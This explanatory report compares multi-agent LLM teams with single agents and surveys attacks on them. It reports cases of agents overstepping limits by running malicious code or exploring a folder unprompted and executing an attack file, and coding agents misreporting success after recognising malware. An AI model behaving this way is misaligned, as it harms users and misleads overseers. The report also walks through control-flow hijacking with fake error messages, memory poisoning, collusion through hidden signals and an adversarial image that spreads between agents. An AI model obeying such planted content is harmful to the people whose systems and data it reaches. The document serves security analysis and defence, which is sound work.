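They also offer a mathematical reason to expect that one agent will do at least as well. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in the single agent's context, and *M* a message that a team member writes from *C*. A result called the Data Processing Inequality then gives

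$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. In the trade-fair example, the web reader reported only that a ticket costs €240. If the page also mentioned a discount for groups of three, the orchestrator could not recover it from that line.

The inequality assumes that the single agent uses its whole context perfectly, and real models don't. Tran and Kiela accept this, and predict that teams will catch up when the context is long or full of distractions. The inequality also doesn't apply to Anthropic's system, because the specialists fetch pages that the single agent might never have read, so their messages aren't summaries of the single agent's context. This may be why teams can do so well at research and so poorly on questions where all the material is provided from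 the start.

### Debate against repeated sampling

Debate has a cheaper rival that involves no teamwork. A program can sample one model several times and keep the most common answer.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debate with voting on 23 small models. In the debate, three agents argued for three rounds, while the vote was taken over nine independent answers. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 percentage points on school mathematics problems and 6.6 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Voting did just as well on both and beat debate by 2.3 points on common-sense questions. Both methods wrote about the same amount, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the agents had to reread a growing transcript in each round.

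In other tests that gave each method the same amount of computation, debate did slightly better or slightly worse than the alternatives. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), which used open-weight models, found that debate had a slight average advantage over voting because its many wins and losses nearly cancelled out. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-7B answered 66.7% of hard MMLU questions correctly when it revised its own answers alone, and 60.7% when copies of it debated. These results are weak evidence about the largest current models, but they show that comparing debate with a single answer proves very little about the value of debate.

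Debates between different models look somewhat more promising. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* reports that mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. Kim and colleagues found that mixing models in a mesh gave only a small benefit, averaging 2 percentage points over the stronger model's own team. In a star, mixing lowered performance by 12.6 points.

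### How teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) identified 14 ways that teams of agents fail, based on a close reading of 150 logs. They then used these failure modes to label more than 1,600 logs from seven frameworks for building teams. The tasks were programming, mathematics and general agent work, and the models included GPT-4, Claude 3 and Qwen2.5.

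| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | An agent ignores the task's requirements, ignores its role, repeats steps, loses the conversation history, or doesn't recognise when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent restarts the conversation, fails to ask for clarification, drifts from the task, withholds information, ignores another agent's input, or acts against its own reasoning |
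| Verification | The team stops too early, checks too little, or accepts a wrong result |

Cemri and colleagues report that agent teams often bring minimal gains on popular benchmarks. *AgenTracer* (2025) cites failure rates of up to 86.7% from their study, but the models are so old that these rates are only of historical interest. The study's list of failures remains more relevant, although Yang and colleagues' warning about blaming teamwork applies to it, since a single agent can also repeat steps, stop early or accept a wrong result.

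Cemri and colleagues tried clearer role descriptions and better orchestration, but these were not enough on their own, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The researchers don't expect better models to solve the problem either. In a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, they compare teams of agents to organisations of capable people that fail because of a flawed structure.

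Newer models still fail in some of these ways. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the list to agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent wrongly approved a faulty output in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Some gap is almost inevitable, since a run ends with a wrong answer only when the mistake goes uncaught. But even successful runs often included a faulty check, and with GPT-OSS-120B half of them did.

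Such failures are hard for the person to notice. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that faulty runs often finish without an error message. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that had to estimate a probability. The later agents didn't check whether the earlier ones had found real evidence, and the chain settled on a confident figure. In another case, the agents criticised one another's answers until a correct minority view disappeared.

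### When a team is worth its cost

A team of agents is most likely to be worth the cost when a task splits into independent parts and a single agent often gets it wrong. Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence for both conditions. Having more to read than fits in one context window is also a good reason to use a team, though the support for this comes mainly from Anthropic's own system and from Tran and Kiela's theory. The answer also has to be valuable enough to justify the tokens. For a short question with one correct answer, a developer should try repeated sampling before a debate.

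Speed can justify using several agents even if their answers are no better. Anthropic cut the time for complex research by up to 90% by running specialist agents in parallel and letting each use several tools at once. A single agent can also use several tools at once, so only part of the speedup comes from having several agents.

Many teams of agents exist for organisational reasons. A company may want separate groups of programmers to maintain separate agents, or may buy one agent from a supplier and build the rest itself. These choices can be sensible, but they are no reason to expect better answers than a single agent would give.

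The office assistant is mostly a team of this kind. The code runner had to wait for both prices, and the mail agent had to wait for the total, so there was little to do in parallel. The star did slightly worse than a single agent on Workbench, the benchmark closest to this sort of work. The main benefit for the employee is that the agent reading strangers' web pages has no access to her email account.

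## What can be attacked in a team of agents that a single model does not have?

The office assistant's web reader cannot access the employee's mailbox, but it sends its reports to the orchestrator, which can have the mail agent send email. A stranger who influences one of those reports may therefore affect the email sent in her name. A stranger cannot do this through a chat model, because it has no mailbox and no other agents.

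### A chat model, one agent and a team

In this table, each system has the weaknesses of the one to its left as well as its own.

| | Chat model | One agent with tools | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an attacker can touch | The prompt, including any text the user pastes into it | Web pages, emails, files, tool descriptions and long-term memory | Messages between agents, shared notes, the orchestrator's plan and the list of agents |
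| What an attacker can misuse | The model's ability to write | The accounts and tools the user gave the agent | Tools that belong to a different agent from the one the attacker reached |
| Private data at risk | The conversation and the training data | Files, mailboxes and past sessions | Whatever one agent tells another |
| Wasted time and money | Very long answers | Endless tool calls | Agents that delegate in circles, or that all wait for one blocked agent |
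| How long the harm can last | Usually one conversation | Until someone cleans the agent's memory | Until someone also finds the copies that other agents made |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly claims that the attack surface, meaning everything an attacker could try to influence, grows with the product of the parts added to an agent, not just their sum. That would be hard to measure, but counting links gives some idea of the growth. Five agents have four links in a star and ten in a mesh. Shared memory can add more. If the office assistant's specialists can write to the notes as well as read them, the web reader can reach the mail agent without going through the orchestrator, and the star works like a mesh.

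Jailbreaks can do more harm in an agent than in a chat model. How much harm they do depends on what the agent's tools are allowed to do (Chu, 2026, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*).

The team is better protected than the single agent in one respect. A single agent with all the tools can read a web page that contains a planted instruction and send an email in its next step. In the office assistant, the instruction can lead to an email only if the web reader includes it in its summary and the orchestrator then includes it in its plan.

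### Where an attacker can start

Yang and colleagues distinguish four starting positions for an attacker. The weakest attacker controls only outside content or services, such as the trade fair's website. This attacker needs no account and may not know that the office assistant exists.

A user-level attacker has a legitimate account. In a department that shares the assistant, the attacker could be a temporary worker who wants to see the manager's budget. The system is supposed to accept this person's requests, so the attack may look like ordinary work.

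A member attacker controls one or more of the agents. For example, the company might have bought its file reader from a dishonest supplier. An infrastructure attacker controls something the whole team depends on, such as the coordinator, the memory store, the router that delivers messages or the monitoring software. An infrastructure attacker who can edit the notes file directly doesn't have to persuade any agent to write to it.

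These are starting positions, from which an attacker's influence can spread. If the web reader follows a planted instruction, it becomes a compromised agent, but the attacker still directly controls only a web page. This distinction matters when comparing experiments, because a 90% success rate for someone who can rewrite every message is little evidence of what a website owner could achieve.

An attacker's power doesn't depend only on its position. A compromised code runner and a compromised mail agent are both members of the team, but they can do different damage. Besides the position, Yang and colleagues want a study to state what the attacker can alter, how long the access lasts and which property the system should protect.

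### Where influence passes between agents

Yang and colleagues identify six points where an attacker's influence can cross from one part of a team to another.

- **Admission** covers which users, agents and data may enter the system. The web reader loads the trade fair's page, and a stranger's text is now inside the team.
- **Message transfer** is communication between agents already inside. The orchestrator receives the ticket price as a report from the web reader, although the figure came from the stranger.
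- **Stored state** carries information to later steps or sessions. The orchestrator saves the price in the shared notes and uses it again three weeks later, without anyone reopening the page.
- **Delegated authority** turns information into action. The mail agent uses the employee's account because the orchestrator asked it to.
- **Group decisions** combine the outputs of several agents. If three of the agents voted on whether an invoice was genuine, two that had read the same forged page would count as two votes.
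- **Monitoring and intervention** cover the checks on everything else. A program that scans outgoing mail might see the €1,500 total but have no record of where the ticket price came from.

An attack may use several of these points in one run, and each step can look acceptable on its own. Control-flow hijacking gets from a web page to a powerful tool in this way.

Messages between agents need different protection from ordinary network traffic. Network software can detect when someone alters a message in transit. According to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), agents usually lack cryptographic authentication and often infer a message's sender from the conversation and the role descriptions. An attacker can therefore make a malicious instruction look like a normal task from another agent.

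Signing the messages would stop an outsider from posing as the web reader. But as Chu notes, a compromised agent's signature is still valid. It shows the orchestrator that the web reader sent the message, but not whose instructions led it to do so.

### Did the team cause the failure?

To keep people from blaming teamwork for every failure in a team, Yang and colleagues describe four roles that interaction can play:

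- An **inherited** weakness stays much the same when the interaction is removed.
- An **amplified** weakness exists in a single agent, but interaction makes it more likely, more lasting or more harmful.
- A **composition-induced** weakness appears only when several agents or steps come together.
- A **structurally multi-agent** weakness concerns a relation between agents, such as collusion, and has no meaning for one agent alone.

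A tester can check whether interaction between agents contributes to a harm by removing the interaction and measuring the difference. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to email the travel budget to a stranger. The tester would first define success, for example as the budget arriving at the stranger's address, and then run the attack many times on the office assistant and on a single agent with the same model, tools, permissions and task. Similar success rates would mean the weakness is inherited, and a clearly higher rate in the team would mean interaction amplifies it. The rate could also be lower in the team. Yang and colleagues accept that interaction sometimes reduces risk, but none of their four labels covers that result.

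It is difficult to compare a single agent with a team while changing only the interaction between agents. A single agent with all the tools has a longer prompt, which may affect how well it resists the attack. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) removed the most obvious differences by giving single agents and teams the same user task, tools and browser. A tester can also keep all the agents in a team and cut one link at a time, for example by stopping the orchestrator from saving the web reader's report.

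In a composition attack, someone combines answers from several agents to learn something that no single answer reveals. *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a contractor who wants to know someone's salary. The contractor asks a payroll agent for the highest salary in the AI research department, then asks a human resources agent who earns the most there. Together, the answers link a name to a salary. To test whether the leak depends on combining the answers, a tester can check whether it disappears when the contractor can ask only one of the agents. The tester should then give both sets of records to a single agent. If that agent also answers both questions, the problem is that the system judges each answer separately, and having two agents may not matter.

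Collusion requires at least two agents, so there is no single-agent version to compare. Ko and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent at one company that writes a price as 12.450 instead of 12.45. The extra zero is a secret signal to another company's inventory agent, which then exaggerates how much stock it needs. A tester could keep both agents and round every price to two decimals before passing it on. If the exaggerated orders stop, the agents were probably using the decimals to coordinate. If they continue, the agents may be using another channel or making the same mistake because they run on the same model.

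### How other researchers divide the problem

Chu sorts attacks by which of seven layers of the system they target and by how long they take. The layers are the foundation model, reasoning, memory, tools, coordination between agents, the surrounding ecosystem of software and suppliers, and governance. The first three time classes cover attacks that take effect at once, later in the same session, or in a later session. The fourth has no fixed time limit and includes hidden behaviour that someone trained into a model, and gradual drift with no single moment of attack.

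One of Chu's examples shows how this differs from Yang and colleagues' scheme. A customer sends a support agent a PDF with hidden text telling the agent to approve the customer's future refunds without checking them. The agent saves the instruction as a fact about the customer. Six weeks later, it retrieves the entry and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000.

In Chu's scheme, this attack passes through the tool and memory layers and takes effect across sessions. It reaches the coordination layer only if the support agent passes the case to a billing agent. Yang and colleagues would describe the attacker as user-level, with influence that crosses admission, stored state and delegated authority. They would count the attack as a weakness of teams only if working with other agents changed the result, because a single agent with a memory could make the same mistake.

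Chu's time classes are useful here. The first session's log shows an ordinary support request and the later one shows an ordinary refund, so anyone checking one session at a time would probably miss the connection.

Chu claims to have proved that a defence at one layer can't detect an attack at another, but this claim is less convincing. The proof assumes that the defence sees only its own layer's data and the attack leaves no trace in that data. The conclusion follows almost immediately from those assumptions, but they don't fit the refund case well. The same instruction appears as text in the PDF, the memory entry and the agent's prompt, so one text filter could catch it in any of these places.

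Ko and colleagues cover only systems whose agents belong to different organisations, where nobody can see all the logs or set rules for everyone. Their usual attacker is one malicious agent. Four of their seven challenges concern behaviour: teams that admit unchecked agents, collusion, conflicting goals, and agents that retrain on one another's updates and drift. The other three concern data: losing track of where information came from, getting around a policy by splitting a request between agents, and keeping data secret while proving that it is genuine.

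They say only collusion and the last data challenge had even partial evidence from earlier work. Their attack examples are scenarios, and in one of them no agent misbehaves. A patient receives an encrypted prescription from a chain of medical agents, decrypts it, changes the dose and sends it to a pharmacy. The pharmacy can't check it against the original because none of the agents ever saw the readable version. Yang and colleagues' six crossing points hardly apply, because the patient changes the prescription after it has left the team.

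The security organisation OWASP (2025) has a list of failure types for practitioners, with separate entries for insecure communication between agents and for cascading failures. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes cascading failures as errors in one agent that spread through connected workflows. These could include an accidental error about a ticket price. Yang and colleagues would count such an error as a security failure only if it broke a property that the system was supposed to protect.

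### Where the evidence is thin

Researchers have studied some of these attacks much more than others. Yang and colleagues list, as primary evidence, 13 works on manipulating a group, 11 on how an attack spreads or persists, and one on exhausting shared resources or disabling the controls. That one is CORBA, in which one agent's blocked state spreads to others.

Most other work on resource exhaustion concerns single agents. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) attacked the loop between an agent and its tools on six models. The agents still completed their tasks but used far more resources, and common filters and monitors rarely flagged the attack. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) mentions related attacks, including one that makes an agent repeat useless actions. A team of agents would probably have these weaknesses too, but the experiments don't show that working in a team makes them worse.

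*From Thinker to Society* (2026) argues that if agents must wait for one another, an attacker can halt the whole team by overloading the manager that hands out tasks. In the office assistant, that manager is the orchestrator. A time limit would end the wait, but the employee still wouldn't get her answer. *From Monoliths to Swarms* tested an attack that traps agents in a circle of delegation. Of four models, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted, with a detection rate of 92%. This is better evidence of a weakness specific to teams, because a circle of delegation needs at least two agents.

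There is also little evidence of gradual goal redirection, partly because it resembles ordinary failure. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that put their own role ahead of the overall task without any attacker. For example, the web reader might keep looking for a cheaper ticket long after the employee has what she needs. *AgentLAB* (2026) does include an attacker, but the target is a single agent rather than a team. The attacker slips small, harmless-looking nudges into product descriptions until a shopping agent that should choose by price starts to favour a brand.

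*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) comes closer to a handoff between agents. It gave models a conversation in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from the original goal, and tested whether they would drift too. More explicit instructions helped some models resist. In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps and then received new instructions to reduce emissions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to the new goal well when it could reason first. These results suggest that an agent can start pursuing the wrong goal because of the text it receives, but they don't show how easily a malicious team member could cause this.

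Chu finds that only 9 of 144 classifications of papers (6.3%) concern slow attacks (those in the last two time classes) on coordination, the ecosystem or governance. Chu considers these the most severe threats and concludes that more severe threats get less research. But 39 of the classifications concern slow attacks and 38 concern those three layers, so about 10 would fall into both groups by chance. Researchers seem to neglect slow attacks and those three layers separately, but not the combination in particular. Chu also classified all the papers alone and did not measure severity.

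More experiments won't show whether an attacker has redirected a system's goal unless someone defines that goal. Suppose the office assistant books one hotel chain more and more often because so many pages recommend it. If the employee never said whether price or comfort mattered more, a tester can't tell whether an attacker has changed the assistant's goal or the assistant has just found a better hotel.

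## How can one malicious web page or email redirect the whole team?

Suppose the owner of the trade fair's website wants to run a program on the employee's computer. The owner can't contact the code runner, and the web reader can't run programs. But the employee wants a ticket price, so the web reader will open a page that the owner wrote. In control-flow hijacking, an attacker uses content like this page to change which agent the orchestrator calls next and what it asks that agent to do.

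### From a false error message to the code runner

The owner replaces the ticket price with a notice that looks like a routine technical error. According to the notice, visitors must run a small program that the page supplies to open the price list. The web reader does its job properly by reporting that it couldn't read the price and passing on the notice's explanation and the program.

The software adds this report to the orchestrator's prompt, next to the plan and the descriptions of the four specialists. The current step is unfinished, the prompt contains an apparent way to finish it, and one of the specialists can run programs, so the orchestrator is likely to ask the code runner to open the price list. The request looks like any other assignment from the orchestrator, and the code runner runs the program. The office assistant asks for approval only before it sends mail, so it doesn't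 ask before running the program. If the program also prints a plausible ticket price, the employee gets her total and has no reason to suspect anything.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) explains the attack by distinguishing data from metadata. Data is the content the orchestrator asked for, such as the price. Metadata reports on how the work is going, and includes progress updates and error messages. The orchestrator uses metadata to decide what to do next, so an attacker who can fake an error message can influence that decision. Ignoring error messages would protect the team from this trick, but would also leave it unable to work around a broken link.

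They write a hijacked run as a chain of actions:

$$A_1^{\alpha} \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow A_n^{\sigma(d')} \rightarrow \text{attack trace}$$

Here $A_1^{\alpha}$ is agent 1 taking action $\alpha$, and $A_n^{\sigma(d')}$ is agent $n$ taking an action that involves the malicious document $d'$. The attacker's chosen actions replace everything after that point, but everything before it is the same as in a harmless run. In the office assistant, the employee's request, the plan and the message to the web reader are the same as when the assistant priced the trip safely, so checking them would not reveal the attack.

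### The confused deputy

Security researchers call this pattern the confused deputy problem, a term that goes back to a 1988 paper by Hardy. A deputy is a program that acts for others and has more authority than some of them. For example, a compiler, which turns programmers' text into runnable programs, may have permission to write to a file of billing records that its users can't change. If a user tells the compiler to save its output under that file's name, the compiler overwrites the billing records. This happens because the compiler doesn't keep track of whether it is using its own permission or the user's.

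In the office assistant, the website's owner has no right to run programs on the employee's computer, but the orchestrator can have the code runner do so. Triedman and colleagues apply the term to the specialists, because a specialist's report makes the attacker's request look like the output of a trusted agent. The term fits the orchestrator at least as well, since the orchestrator has the authority the attacker needs.

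Each agent could check its own step and find nothing wrong. The web reader describes the page accurately, running a program is a reasonable response to the obstacle it reports, and the agent that assigns the work to the code runner is entitled to do so. To notice the attack, the code runner would need to know who first suggested the program, and its prompt may not contain that information. The web reader has the information in its prompt but doesn't decide what to run.

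### How often the attack worked

Triedman and colleagues tested the attack on three open-source frameworks for building teams of agents: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. They changed the default settings as little as possible. The AutoGen team had separate agents for reading files, browsing the web, writing code and running it. The researchers tried three ways of choosing which of these agents acts next. Magentic-One uses an orchestrator that keeps a task ledger, much like Magentic-UI's progress ledger. Selector uses an orchestrator without a ledger, and round robin gives every agent a turn in a fixed order. They ran the tests with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all from 2024, but CrewAI worked only with the two OpenAI models.

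In the main test, the user asked the team to look at a web page, and the page led the team to download a file. The attack succeeded if the team then tried to run a program that would give the attacker remote control of the computer. The researchers used two wordings of the user's request and three kinds of false error, with ten attempts for each combination, so each percentage in this table is based on 60 attempts.

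| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, round robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI, default | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The abstract of the paper's later version gives a success rate of 58% to 90% for web attacks, which is the range for GPT-4o alone. The first version gave 45% to 64%, averaged over the models, but those averages don't match the results in the table. AutoGen's printed averages for web pages fit its results for local files, and vice versa, so someone probably swapped the two columns. Recalculating the averages from the table gives a range of about 49% to 77%.

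With 60 attempts, a rate near 60% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the differences between AutoGen's three arrangements on GPT-4o may be due to chance. The frameworks are also hard to compare because the researchers adjusted the malicious instructions for each one.

Rerouting seems to be only part of what makes the attack work. In round-robin systems, the agents take turns in a fixed order, so planted content can't change which agent comes next, yet the attack still succeeded in 60% to 100% of attempts. Agents in all these systems see part of the history of what the others did, so the agent that runs code can find the false error there when its turn comes. A fixed order therefore doesn't protect a team if a powerful agent has a place in it and reads the same text as everyone else.

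The attack's success rate also varied with the type of content. A malicious local file, which stands in for something like a saved email attachment, hijacked AutoGen teams on GPT-4o in 87% to 97% of attempts. The rate was 68% in CrewAI and 8% in MetaGPT. When a single web page held both the false error and the program, AutoGen's rate on GPT-4o was between 27% and 37%. A screenshot with no machine-readable text succeeded about as often (25% to 37%), and with Gemini 1.5 Pro it succeeded in 42% to 65% of attempts. When the researchers recorded a video in which they read the attack aloud, the agent team occasionally transcribed the speech and ran the program.

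Triedman and colleagues tried another version of the attack only on CrewAI. It aimed to make the team compile a profile of the user's personal data and send it to the attacker. With GPT-4o in every role, this succeeded in 37% of attempts when the malicious content was in a local file and 27% when it was on a web page. With GPT-4o mini as the orchestrator and GPT-4o specialists, the rates were 23% and 18%. They think a stronger orchestrator is more reliable at completing an attack with many steps, presumably because of the same ability that makes it better at legitimate tasks with many steps.

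### Why ordinary injections failed

For comparison, the researchers tried three indirect prompt injection templates from earlier studies, which succeeded in at most 1% of attempts in the setups where they measured this. They also had the user directly ask the teams to run the malicious program. Teams using GPT-4o never ran it, and teams using GPT-4o mini ran it in 6% of attempts, while teams using the two Gemini models ran it in 37% and 41%.

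GPT-4o is the clearest case. It never ran the program when a user asked it to, but did in most attempts when a web page presented running it as the way to get past an error. A developer who tests only whether each model refuses harmful requests would therefore misjudge how safe the team is.

The comparison is weaker evidence that control-flow hijacking is a separate kind of attack. Triedman and colleagues wrote their false errors for teams that read files and run code, but they took the ordinary injections from other research. Equally tailored injections might have done much better. The researchers also didn't test a single agent with all the tools, which could fall for the same false error. Yang and colleagues would want to see that test before attributing the attack's success to the use of a team.

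### Agents that recognised the danger

In several runs, an agent noticed the problem and the team went ahead anyway. One AutoGen agent refused to write malicious code. The agent that reads files then wrote some itself, with a comment that it was dangerous and should not be executed, and the agent that runs code executed it.

In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and put warnings in the code, but reported success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator saw only the report, so it told the coding agent to run the code. A refusal protects a team only if the other agents learn about it and stop looking for another way to finish the task.

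An orchestrator's caution didn't always stop the attack either. In another CrewAI run, the orchestrator reasoned that running the file might be unsafe and decided to read it safely. It practised on a dummy file it had created, found that this wasn't what the user wanted, then returned to the malicious file and ran it.

In one case, a user asked AutoGen to describe a harmless file in a folder that also contained several attack files. After finishing the task, the team explored the folder on its own, found one of the attack files and ran it, even though no one had tried to lure it to the file.

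### Would newer models resist?

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of these experiments on models from 2026, and the 2024 results don't show whether a stronger model would be safer. In AutoGen, web pages hijacked GPT-4o mini more often (88% to 100%) than GPT-4o (58% to 73%), but local files hijacked GPT-4o mini less often (35% to 70%) than GPT-4o (87% to 97%). Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, from 2025, states that more capable models show higher attack rates, but gives no figures of its own.

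Current models may well be better at recognising a suspicious program, but the attack also relies on the orchestrator working around errors, which developers want models to get better at. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the circular-delegation attack in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, and that resistance may not carry over to hijacking, because circular delegation wastes the team's time, whereas a hijacker wants a particular agent to do something harmful.

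### Design choices that expose a team

Trail of Bits, a security company, built several small teams of agents with Google's Agent Development Kit and hijacked each in a different way. It doesn't name the model or say how often the attacks worked, so developers can use the demonstrations as examples of what a design allows but can't estimate from them how likely an attack is to succeed.

In the simplest case, an orchestrator directs a web agent and an agent that runs code. The web agent reads a malicious page and passes the request planted there directly to the code agent. In the office assistant, the request would also have to get past the orchestrator, but Triedman and colleagues' results suggest that this would not be very hard.

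Another team lets its web agent save the user's preferences. A malicious page plants a preference for the web agent to send any code it finds to the code agent without asking the user. Nothing harmful happens until the user later opens another page, and by then the instruction looks like the user's own preference. Trail of Bits recommends that an agent's memory accept only values from a fixed list where possible, such as "Fahrenheit" or "Celsius" for a weather assistant.

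Tools can mislead an agent in a similar way. One demonstration adds a tool whose name suggests that it makes web search results safe to read, so the agent uses it. When the tool encounters certain content, it inserts malicious instructions into its output.

Loops between agents let one attack prepare the next. In one of the teams, the web agent can call the code agent, which can create web pages that the web agent can read. A malicious page leads the code agent to publish a second page, and the web agent then reads the second page and saves a harmful preference from it. Deleting the first page wouldn't remove the preference.

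Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. In the Trail of Bits version, the web agent reads a malicious page and then some medical records. It then gives the code agent code that contains the records and sends them to the attacker. The office assistant divides the three elements among its specialists, which helps only as long as the orchestrator doesn't combine them for an attacker.

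In the last demonstration, a model inspects everything that comes from the web as a security check. The attacker gets around it by hiding an instruction in the web address, which the user pastes into the request. The check misses the instruction because it covers only page content. The office assistant would have the same gap if it scanned web pages but not its own agents' reports.

### Protocol pivoting

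A team that uses MCP for tools and A2A for delegation can also lose track of authority where the two protocols meet. Each protocol has its own rules about who may do what, but neither covers the step from one to the other. *Cross-protocol Attack Surface Analysis in Multi-agent AI Systems*, from March 2026, argues that no existing security framework examines this boundary. Two months later, the preprint *Protocol Pivoting* gave a name to attacks that enter through one protocol and use the trust gained there to reach something available only through another.

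The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin describes such an attack in an internet standards draft from June, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026). An agent reads a planted instruction and uses an MCP tool to contact a service inside the company. It then delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which inherits the company's trust in the first. The second agent then negotiates with an outside business in the first agent's name. The draft includes no test of this chain and identifies it as an area for further analysis.

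Mohiuddin also looked for flaws in real MCP servers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang all fixed a type of flaw that Mohiuddin had found, called server-side request forgery. An MCP server with this flaw opens a web address from an agent without checking where it leads. The server is often inside the company's network, so it can reach systems that an outsider can't. Anyone who influences the agent can then use the server's access to reach those systems, which makes the server a "confused deputy".

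The flaw in Google's tool for connecting agents to databases has a severity rating of 8.0 out of 10. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), the tool checked user input but followed redirects without checking their destination, so a request to a permitted address could end up at an internal one. Google's fix added lists of allowed and blocked addresses. At JPMorgan, one tool checked addresses against a list of approved websites, but another tool on the same server opened any address it received. Mohiuddin reported a similar problem with five US federal government servers and says his findings there are still unresolved. A flaw in a tool from the security company Rapid7 had a much lower rating of 2.7, and Rapid7 fixed it in September.

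Mohiuddin predicted in May that developers who share no code would make the same mistake, and these cases support him. JPMorgan copied its server from an Amazon project that never opened addresses supplied by the caller, so the flaw didn't come with the copied code. The flaw also appears to be common. CloudSEK, another security company, cites a BlueRock Security survey that found it in 36.7% of more than 7,000 MCP servers.

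But a forged request from one server is only one part of a protocol pivot. Infobae, for example, reported that an attacker can have one agent pass malicious instructions to others in the same organisation. The official record of the Google flaw mentions no second agent or handover. An attacker could combine such a flaw with delegation, as the June draft describes, but the flaw is not evidence that anyone has.

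Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec, who has also studied attacks on MCP, doesn't think protocol pivoting is a new class of attack. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* paraphrases him as saying that it is essentially a form of prompt injection. He is right about how the attack begins, and Trail of Bits says the same of control-flow hijacking. The separate name is useful mainly because it shows developers where they could intervene. Even if nobody can stop an agent from following a planted instruction, a server can check an address before opening it, which programmers have known how to do for years, and the second agent can check whether the first was entitled to make its request.

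### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers have also broken into agents that ordinary customers use. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that four research teams had done so within ten days. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. In October, Salt Labs attacked Manus, a commercial agent, with a single email. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* explains that Manus normally recognised hidden instructions and warned the user. The researchers disguised harmless test code in an unusual encoding, and Manus decoded and ran it before giving the warning. The maker of Manus has since fixed the flaw.

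The Manus attack, a demonstration with no victim, shows that one email can still get code to run in a product from 2026. The published account describes no handover between agents, so it doesn't show that a team of agents makes this easier.

There is some evidence of real attempts. CloudSEK dates the first confirmed malicious MCP server in public circulation to September 2025. It was a software package called postmark-mcp with a hidden backdoor, so the attacker didn't need to mislead an agent with planted text. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* covers a study in which Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components. Of the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained planted instructions or misleading tool descriptions. Ox also flagged some agent skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent loads for a particular job, and 44% of those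 directed agents to send data out. The study's figures don't show how many agents followed the instructions.

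## How do harmful instructions and private data pass from agent to agent?

A hijacker needs only one route to an agent with a useful tool. Some attackers also want a planted instruction to reach every agent in the team or to still work weeks later. Private information can leak along the same routes, from an agent that is allowed to read it to one that isn't.

An instruction can spread because one agent's output goes into the next agent's prompt. Suppose the office assistant's web reader opens a page that contains an instruction to recommend a certain hotel. The web reader may obey, but its short report will probably leave out the instruction, so the orchestrator never sees it. If the page also contains an instruction to copy the whole text into the report, the orchestrator receives both instructions. Each agent that complies then passes them to the next.

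### A picture that spreads through a crowd

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, showed this kind of spread with an image instead of text. Their agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that accepts images, and each had a short chat history and an album of up to ten images. In each round, software randomly paired questioners with answerers. The questioner picked an image from its album, wrote a question about it and sent both to the answerer, which replied and stored the image in its own album.

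The researchers slightly altered an ordinary picture so that a questioner with it in its album would pick it whatever the topic, ask a harmful question, and get a harmful answer. The answerer then had the picture too, and would show it to a later partner. To make one picture work on many different agents, the researchers tuned it on 512 chat records from a separate group. Such tuning requires access to the model's internal numbers, which anyone can get if the model is open.

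In a group of 256 agents, only one album contained the picture at the start. After 16 rounds, about 90% of the agents were producing the harmful text, or 81% to 87% when conversations were more varied. After 24 rounds, the share was about 98% or more. Written instructions to spread harmful content infected no agents in the same setting.

The paper's title refers to a simulation with a million agents, in which the picture infected almost all of them within 27 to 31 rounds. According to one caption, the infection began with one agent, but in the description of the experiment, the researchers started by putting the picture in 1,024 albums to save computing. The larger number fits the results better, because an infected agent is the questioner only half of the time, so infections can grow by at most 50% a round on average. Starting from one agent, that would give at most about 290,000 infections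 after 31 rounds.

### When an infection grows and when it dies out

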